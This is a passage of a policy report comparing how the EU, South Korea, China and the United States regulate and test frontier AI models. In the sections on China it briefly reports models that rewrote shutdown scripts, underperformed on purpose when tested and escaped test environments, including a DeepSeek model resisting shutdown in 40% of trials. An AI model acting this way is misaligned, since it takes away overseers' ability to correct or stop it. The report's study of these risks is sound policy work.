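Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The developer can then also ask to see the Commission's file, and receives the documents cited in the findings with other companies' secrets removed. Normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named in advance can read the full versions, and even they cannot see the Commission's internal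 papers.

Developers also have rights when the Commission wants to impose a measure, such as a withdrawal, instead of a fine. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. That article requires an authority to state its exact grounds and, unless the matter is too urgent, to give the company at least ten working days to comment before it acts.

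The Commission has five years from a breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court does not count toward these limits. If a developer broke the rules in September 2026 and the Commission sent it a request for information about the breach in March 2030, the deadline would move from September 2031 to March 2035.

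A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions at the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a company ordered to withdraw a model would have to ask the judges for a temporary stay. EU judges have unlimited jurisdiction when they review fines, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase them.

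### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers a document titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. News reports give later dates because the Commission disclosed the requests in stages. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirming on 26 August that it had used the powers "this week". The Commission told the press on 1 September, the date given in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

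In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cited Euronews's account of a summit in Dublin, where Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She had listed the same subjects in August, so she was probably describing the same requests rather than a new round.

The requests had two strands, one of which covered safety. In that strand, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

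The copyright and transparency strand went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had found that many developers published sketchy summaries or none.

Sources differ on what the reported figure of "more than 30" companies covers. Euractiv gives it as the number of companies asked about copyright, while Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and The Star give it as the total. Borak places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Both accounts of the figure can be right if most or all of the companies asked about safety were also asked about copyright. Mätzler's account supports this, since he describes the safety questions as additional ones for developers of upper-tier models. The Commission has not published a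 list of recipients, so the number of companies that had to answer safety questions is unknown.

The title "Simple request" may matter legally because, in EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The text of the AI Act is stricter. Article 91 requires the developer to reply, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. But Euractiv reports that the Commission would first send an unresponsive company a second request, and only then could it fine the company for not replying. A developer could therefore gain some time by not answering the first request.

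### Whether 36 people are enough

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The August requests alone went to almost as many companies, although other parts of the AI Office can presumably handle the answers on copyright. The unit must also read the Model Reports and updates that the Code's signatories send.

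A small unit may be able to manage, because few companies develop upper-tier models and the Act makes them do most of the testing themselves. The unit can also call on the Scientific Panel, outside experts and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. If its main job is to read reports and ask hard questions about them, 36 capable people could do a lot.

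Critics want the office to check developers' claims for itself. In November 2026, three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify information such as developers' compute use and evaluation results.

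Testing developers' safety claims would take far more work than reading their reports. To check a claim that a model cannot help build a biological weapon, evaluators need specialists, a secure place to work, a lot of computing power and several weeks. Hiring outsiders is of limited help because many people with the right skills have recently worked for a developer, and the Commission has to weigh those contracts when it judges their independence. A unit of 36 could probably investigate one or two models in depth at a time, but it could not routinely repeat the tests on every major release.

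### Where enforcement stands in December 2026

By early December the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding, a model evaluation, an order or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. It was still gathering information. According to Uuk, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about that summer's safety incidents. The Star describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. The open letter's signatories want the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

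The AI Office's procedures are also incomplete. The rules in force since August cover cases about models, but in November the Commission was still consulting on a separate regulation for cases about finished AI systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* shows.

The AI Office has so far chosen to ask questions, but four months is a short time for a case of this kind. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal proceeding, against X, in December 2023 and did not impose a fine until December 2025. Developers release new models every few months, so if an AI Act case took as long, the model at issue would probably be obsolete before the Commission decided the case, unless it used interim measures or settled the matter through binding commitments.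 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a Lawfare analysis published before the powers took effect, argued that the office's choices in its first months would shape whether developers treated the Code as a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture.

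## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, like the EU, has put a government authority in charge of frontier developers, but that authority, the Ministry of Science and ICT, has postponed most enforcement until at least January 2027. South Korea enacted the AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's English translation gives its full title as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

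Much of the Act promotes the AI industry through measures such as data centers, start-up support and public purchasing. In the official list of articles (Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2026), only Articles 31 to 36 set out companies' duties for the AI they offer, and only Article 32 is devoted to the safety of the most powerful models. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called Article 32 a world first. Similar duties had already applied in the EU since August 2025 and in California for three weeks, so the claim is true only among national governments.

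Article 32 leaves most of the detail to other documents. An enforcement decree sets the compute threshold. On the day the law took effect, the ministry released guidelines explaining how to comply, but Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026) describes them as a reference document that the ministry may revise. In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice that would make much of this guidance binding.

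### Which models the safety duty covers

Article 32 covers a model only if its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations, it uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and it carries a risk of widespread and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The compute threshold is a total, as in California, though some English accounts misstate it as operations per second.

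Article 32 therefore imposes no duties on the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the background section, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, although the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk. Even a model above 10^26 operations can fall outside Article 32. A developer could argue that its two-year-old model no longer uses state-of-the-art technology, or that safeguards have removed the risk of serious effects. The European Commission rejects the second argument from developers, but the wording of the Korean conditions seems to allow it.

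Jie reported in January that the duty would apply to very few advanced models. Neither the ministry nor any developer appears to have publicly identified a model that met all three conditions in 2026. Some models may still have met them, because a developer that concludes its model is covered must tell the ministry but does not have to tell the public.

The draft notice would count all computation related to training, from preparing the data to fine-tuning, according to BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. A developer could leave out computation that did not materially improve the model's performance. This would presumably exclude a failed training run, but the draft does not define material improvement, and a developer near the threshold would have good reason to interpret the exclusion broadly.

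### Companies that modify a model

The duty normally falls on the company that trained the model, but it can pass to another company that substantially modifies the model. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists the guidelines' examples of such changes, which include retraining at least a third of the parameters, fine-tuning that changes the model's risks, and building the model into a high-impact system.

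Korea's threshold of a third of the parameters is very different from the EU's threshold of a third of the original compute. Ordinary full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, even if it uses only a few million words of text and a tiny fraction of the original compute. Many businesses that fine-tune a covered model could therefore meet the Korean threshold, but almost none would meet the EU's.

The draft notice would also cover a company whose changes push a model over the threshold. For example, a developer might train a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations, and a Korean company might add 3 × 10^24 to adapt it for engineering work, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The original developer would have no safety duty. If the other two conditions are met, the Korean company would have to meet the whole duty, including assessing risks from the original training, though it supplied only 3% of the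 computation.

BSA objects that the company that knows least about how the model was built would have to document it. BSA wants to limit a modifier's duty to the risks its own changes create. That would be fairer to the modifier, but nobody would be responsible under Article 32 for the other 97% of the training unless the ministry also extended the duty to the original developer.

### What a covered developer must do

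A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and run a system for managing them. Under the guidelines, according to Eichen, the developer uses research, past incidents and adversarial tests to look for errors, bias, security flaws and ways to misuse the model. It updates its written record every quarter.

People from several disciplines then assess how severe and how likely each risk is, how often it might occur and how well the company could manage it. They must be independent of the teams that develop, market and sell the model. Plans to reduce a risk need approval, at a higher level for greater risks. After carrying out a plan, the company repeats the assessment to see if the plan worked. Neither the three conditions nor this process depends on a particular test or passing score, so the developer still decides how thoroughly to test for dangerous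 capabilities.

The developer must send the ministry its documentation within three months of determining that a model meets the conditions. If it later modifies the model in a way that increases the risk, or discovers a new risk, it must send an update within one month. A company that makes its determination on the day of release could sell the model for almost three months before the ministry received the documentation. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office should normally have a Model Report by the day the model goes on the market.

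### Incident reports

Developers must also watch for safety incidents and report them to the ministry. The guidelines define these as events that significantly affect life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety. Their examples include loss of control, major malfunctions, harmful or illegal outputs, and accidental exposure of personal data.

The developer must file its first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. It must then report on its initial response within seven days and on the outcome within 15. The draft notice would count both later deadlines from the first report. If a developer notified the ministry on 2 March, it would have until 9 March to describe its initial response and until 17 March to explain the cause, measure the damage, deal with any remaining risk and set out how it will prevent a repeat.

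BSA argues that the definition of an incident is too loose. The draft refers to fundamental rights, and South Korea's constitution protects many, including privacy, property, free expression and the choice of an occupation. A company whose chatbot revealed one customer's medical history might thus have to report it within a day, while SB 53 would not require a report. BSA warns that companies might report trivial errors, or assess fewer risks so that fewer events count as materialized risks. It would limit reports to specific harms such as death, serious injury and substantial property damage.

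BSA's complaint about the 15-day outcome report is the most convincing, since engineers may need months to find out why a large model misbehaved. The EU's Code allows 60 days after an incident is resolved. The case against the 24-hour deadline is weaker if the first report can be brief. BSA points to California's 15 days as a better model, but California's AB 1 would cut that to 24 hours. BSA also wants the deadline to start only when a company has confirmed an incident, which would give companies a reason to investigate slowly.

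### High-impact AI

Articles 33 to 35 impose separate duties for "high-impact AI", a category defined by a system's use rather than its training compute. It can include a small program that ranks job applicants, and doesn't automatically include frontier models. The Act lists ten fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, hiring and lending, and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. The government can add others by decree.

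An AI system in a listed field is high-impact only if it could also significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The company must make that judgment, and the guidelines give human oversight great weight in many fields. For example, a lending system generally isn't high-impact if a loan officer with real authority studies its recommendation and makes the decision, but it probably is if the officer approves every recommendation. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry, but the answer does not bind a court.

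Here, both developers and the businesses that use their AI to provide services must manage risks, be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, keep people in charge of the system, and document all this. A business that has not materially changed the system can adopt much of the developer's work. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can be subject to both sets of rules, for instance if a hospital used a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to choose treatments.

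The public learns more about high-impact systems than about frontier models. A company with a high-impact system must post the main points of its risk-management plan, its plan for explaining results and its measures to protect users, along with the name and contact details of the person responsible, though it can withhold trade secrets. It must keep the full documentation for five years and give it to the ministry on request. Under Article 32, a frontier developer submits its results to the minister. The guidance summarized by Eichen adds incident reports to the ministry but no duty to publish the results or the reports. A lender with a modest scoring program may therefore have to tell the public more about its risk management than the developer of one of the world's most capable models. California would require that developer to publish its safety framework and transparency report.

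### Representatives of foreign companies

The Act applies to AI from abroad if it affects South Korea's market or users, but not to AI used solely for national defense or security. A foreign company with no address or place of business in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of three tests, which the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
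- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in the previous year;
- more than one million Korean users a day on average over the last three months of the previous year.

A company fined for disobeying a corrective order needs a representative whatever its size. The representative submits the safety results required by Article 32, asks the ministry whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its duties for high-impact systems.

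None of the tests is based on training compute, so a well-funded foreign laboratory with a covered model but little revenue and few Korean users would have to send its results to the ministry but would not need a contact in the country for officials.

### Investigations, orders and fines

The ministry can demand information, inspect companies and order them to correct a breach. According to Venture Square's guide for start-ups, *The Basic AI Act*, the ministry can also order a company to suspend the activity under Article 40.

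The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a fiftieth of SB 53's maximum for one violation. It applies to three breaches: failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a required representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. The ministry could therefore fine a foreign developer immediately for failing to appoint a representative, but not for neglecting the safety duty. If a developer of a covered model never assessed its risks, the ministry would have to investigate and order it to do so, and could fine it only if it refused.

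A fine of this size would not deter a company that spends billions on training. A suspension order could matter much more, because the company could lose its Korean customers. But the Act's financial penalty for ignoring that order is the same 30 million won, so the order's force depends largely on how much the company values its reputation and relationship with the government.

These penalties are mostly on hold because the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, which cannot end before 22 January 2027. Eichen stresses that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this period. Shin & Kim describe a broader pause that also covers investigations and orders, with exceptions for serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Both are probably right, since the ministry still has the legal power but has said it will rarely use it.

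### The first year

The ministry has spent much of 2026 revising its rules. In March it set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil-society organizations to propose improvements to the Act. BSA, which takes part in the group, expects it to consider whether training compute is still the right criterion and whether the duties should apply to models or to finished systems. BSA therefore asked the ministry in August to postpone the notice on Article 32, so that companies would not build procedures for rules that might soon change.

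The National Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. The remaining amendments came into force on 21 July 2026. They mainly concern public purchasing of AI and help for people with poor access to it, and did little for frontier safety. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a summary of the accompanying draft decree, lists job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region among those with poor access.

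Companies have complained more about high-impact AI. 이데일리's six-month review, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), found that industry still had concerns about the criteria for identifying it. By September the ministry was revising its guidelines to make those criteria more specific, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the newspaper that the country needed responsible development more than a slower pace. His ministry is also preparing a national AI safety plan with about 25 representatives of companies, public bodies and the research community, and aims to finish it in December (김, *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*, 2026).

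Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised the Act's emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). Other industry groups were more critical before the law took effect. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called compute thresholds a blunt tool and argued that the Act should have assessed how companies' systems perform instead of requiring reports on their processes.

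Civil-society groups criticized the regulation as "virtually non-existent" when the ministry opened its draft decree to public comment in November 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* also accused the ministry of narrowing the law by setting the compute threshold at ten times the EU's and declining to add any fields to the high-impact list.

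The first year mostly supports the civil-society groups on frontier models. The Act's duties are demanding on paper, and some are stricter than California's, but no developer is publicly known to be subject to them. ITIF's objection to process-heavy reporting may prove right once a developer has to comply, but that burden may not have fallen on anyone yet.

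## China's filing and security assessment rules

China began regulating generative AI in August 2023, before California, the EU or South Korea, but its rules have no compute threshold and no special tier for the most capable models. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to any company that uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The strictest duties apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people.

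The measures exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would not apply to a developer that trained a model with 10^27 operations and used it only to automate its own research. A company that offers a public chatbot built on a small model can therefore have more duties than one that keeps a far more powerful model to itself. SB 53, by contrast, covers catastrophic risk from internal use.

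The duties fall on the company that offers the service, even if another company trained the model. It is less clear whether a developer that only publishes a model's weights is offering a service. The measures mention programming interfaces but not downloads, so the developer could argue that the duties fall only on the companies that later run the model for the public.

### Steps before a launch

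Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot almost certainly qualifies, because it can discuss politics with millions of people. A tool that only turns a factory's sensor readings into maintenance notes probably doesn't.

A company with a qualifying service must carry out a security assessment of its training data, the model's answers and its safeguards. It can do this itself or hire an outside assessor.

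The company must also file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The filing describes the algorithm's type and purpose and includes the company's own assessment of it. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which govern this step, allow a company to file up to ten working days after launch.

The CAC also requires a separate filing for the model, which in practice has to come before the launch. The Interim Measures do not mention this step, but it has become the most important one. The CAC can decline to accept the filing, so it works much like a license. The company applies through the CAC's provincial office and submits its assessment report, keyword list and test questions. Officials can test the model before the application goes to the national office. A company whose product only calls a model that has already completed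 this process can usually use a simpler procedure, called registration, with the local office.

### The test in the national standard

The current test comes from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the new standard.

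"GB/T" means that a standard is recommended, not mandatory. But according to its introduction, this standard supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting a model approved.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information;
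- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or occupation;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy;
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information and automatic control.

The company writes its own test questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws random samples from them. People check one sample of answers, and software checks another using keywords and classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it every week.

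| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content, checked by people | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Prohibited content, checked by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering the first two groups of risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
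| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% requirement applies to the model's original output, so a company cannot meet it by filtering out bad answers afterwards. The questions the model should answer include subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

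The standard also sets numerical limits for training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable. Software must check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be acceptable.

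Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. People find 940 of 1,000 answers acceptable (94%), and software accepts 925 of another 1,000 (92.5%). The chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97%). But it fails because it refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), and the limit is 15. If further training led it to answer six more of those questions without lowering its other scores, it would pass.

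A model could also pass with a serious flaw, because the standard sets no minimum score for each risk. In the smallest permitted question bank, 50 of the 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism or extremism, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that promoted terrorism in all 25 answers and made no other mistakes would score 97.5%. The refusal test might not catch it either. With 20 such questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered all 12 could still refuse 96% of the sample. The model would meet the numerical requirements, though officials who read the answers would probably notice the pattern.

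CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What the test leaves out

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as content that promotes terrorism or that other laws prohibit. But the test measures how often a model produces prohibited content, not how much it could help a determined attacker.

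The standard's test of answers includes none of the dangerous-capability tests described in the background section. For instance, a model might refuse every question about pathogens in the test and still give expert help to someone who knew how to get around its safeguards. An agent could also steal a password and copy its own weights without writing any prohibited text.

### The safety governance frameworks

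Chinese officials have addressed these severe risks mainly in a separate series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which TC260 produces with guidance from the CAC. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version, from September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. Framework 2.0, released a year later, added that such behavior could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. It also made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles.

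Framework 2.0 warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the framework as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's unwavering focus on information content.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) succeeded it on 14 September 2026 and is more concrete, partly because it could draw on real events. It describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they recognized a test, and broke out of test environments into outside systems. It also raises the possibility that AI will accelerate its own improvement beyond what people can predict or control. It criticizes both open models and closed ones, whose safeguards outsiders struggle to audit.

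None of this creates an enforceable duty to test. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes Framework 3.0 as "not mandatory" but expects regulators may use it as a benchmark. That could matter because the CAC has so much discretion over filings. An official who had read the framework might ask a developer about shutdown tests, and the developer would have good reason to answer, but nobody outside the process would know whether the official had asked.

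### What changed in 2026

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a new clause that commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The clause does not require developers to test for severe risks. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, described it as a sign of continued attention from policymakers. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendments also raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million).

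China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set some of the shortest deadlines anywhere. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. A hacker's attack on a developer's servers could qualify. The rules probably would not cover a case in which a model deceived its developer in the laboratory without damaging a network or exposing data, although California could require a report. The Interim Measures separately require companies to report illegal content that their services generate.

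In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first sign that Beijing treats agents as a subject of regulation in their own right. The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Binding rules on humanlike AI companions followed on 15 July. They ban virtual romantic partners for minors, but AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version softened several other requirements.

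China has not adopted a binding law specifically for frontier models. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models to address concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) described a broader plan for safety standards from development through deployment, which had no timetable at that point. The State Council has called for faster work on AI legislation, and a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August that research on a broader law was accelerating. Three groups of legal scholars have written model AI laws, but these are not government bills.

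### Penalties and secrecy

The CAC has its greatest power before a launch. A company cannot lawfully open a qualifying service to the public if the CAC does not accept its filing, and unlike California's attorney general, the CAC does not need to go to court. This gives companies a strong reason to satisfy officials even on points that the written rules leave vague.

After launch, officials can inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data, models and algorithms. They impose penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other existing laws. Where those laws provide no penalty, officials can warn the company, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they can suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures, which in practice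 means blocking it.

The best-known enforcement cases of 2026 concerned labeling. In April, according to Mills, the CAC had local authorities issue warnings and correction orders over the apps Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, which had not properly labeled AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labeling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. There is no public record of a penalty for failing to test whether a model could help with weapons or escape human control.

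The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed filing, but not the applications it rejected, its reasons, or the models' test scores. Officials involved in assessments and inspections must keep commercial secrets confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether most models pass easily or only after months of changes, or learn from a filing how a model performed in any test for severe risks.

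### What developers have promised

Developers' voluntary promises cover some of the risks that the national standard omits. Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. In December of that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a Chinese industry alliance's commitments to test their models for dangerous behavior and be more open about their safety work. Alibaba has since published a report on its adversarial testing and content screening, according to AI Safety in China.

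DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 by publishing a summary of its systemic risk policy. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, lists four main risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These closely match the four in the EU's Code of Practice. If DeepSeek plans to release a model openly, it tests the model without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters.

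The policy then compares the model with its competitors in each area of risk:

- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can release it after the ordinary safety assessments.
- **L2:** it equals or exceeds the strongest open model but is weaker than the leading closed models. DeepSeek must analyze whether it comes too close to a "red line", add safeguards and get approval from its ethics committee.
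- **L3:** it equals or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless its analysis finds a sufficient safety margin.

ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) adds that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability. The ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams. It invites outside experts only when it considers this necessary.

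The argument for comparing models this way is that a new open model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. But the comparison gets more permissive with every release. Once any company publishes a model that is better at biology, DeepSeek's next model can be almost as good and still count as L1. DeepSeek also records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so outsiders may be unable to check it. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

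Independent tests suggest why the promises matter. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that one of the company's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The higher figure is more relevant to anyone who downloads the weights. The national standard's question banks would not have required DeepSeek to run that test.

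## Voluntary testing in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan

The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have no national law that requires developers to test frontier models. American and British officials do examine some models before release, with the companies' permission. SB 53 does not give California the power to do the same. The US federal government did have a binding rule for a little over a year.

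### The 2023 order and its repeal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to require regular reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to describe its training plans, its protection of the model's weights, and the model's results in adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters that could reach 10^20 operations a second also had to report. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 of the chips in the background section's example.

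The order required companies to report test results but did not itself require any particular test, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon would have had little to report about that risk.

Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from companies to assess the industries that national defense depends on. Anyone who willfully refuses such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Critics argued that a power to survey industry did not authorize a permanent reporting duty for software companies, but no court decided the question. The Commerce Department began demanding information in early 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

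### The testing agreements

The Biden administration had also set up a small AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute relied on agreements with companies, so it survived the repeal. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

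Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. The center later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

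The center tests for what it calls demonstrable risks, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control, which both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice cover, is not one of those examples. The center also assesses foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behavior.

Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists, gives regular feedback. Some work can take place in classified facilities. Developers can use the findings to improve their models but have no duty to do so.

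The public used to see some of the results. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites reports that, within days of a new executive order in June 2026, the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments. The halt may not have been total, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026).

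The center is also short of money and leaders. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned in October to have three senior officials from the center report to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Supporters hope the move will bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry.

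### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Until then the administration had mostly tried to remove AI rules. After the announcement, according to CSIS, it briefly considered requiring government review of the most capable models before their release.

The order Trump signed on 2 June is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model does well enough to be designated a "covered frontier model". Training compute does not determine the designation, so a small model could qualify.

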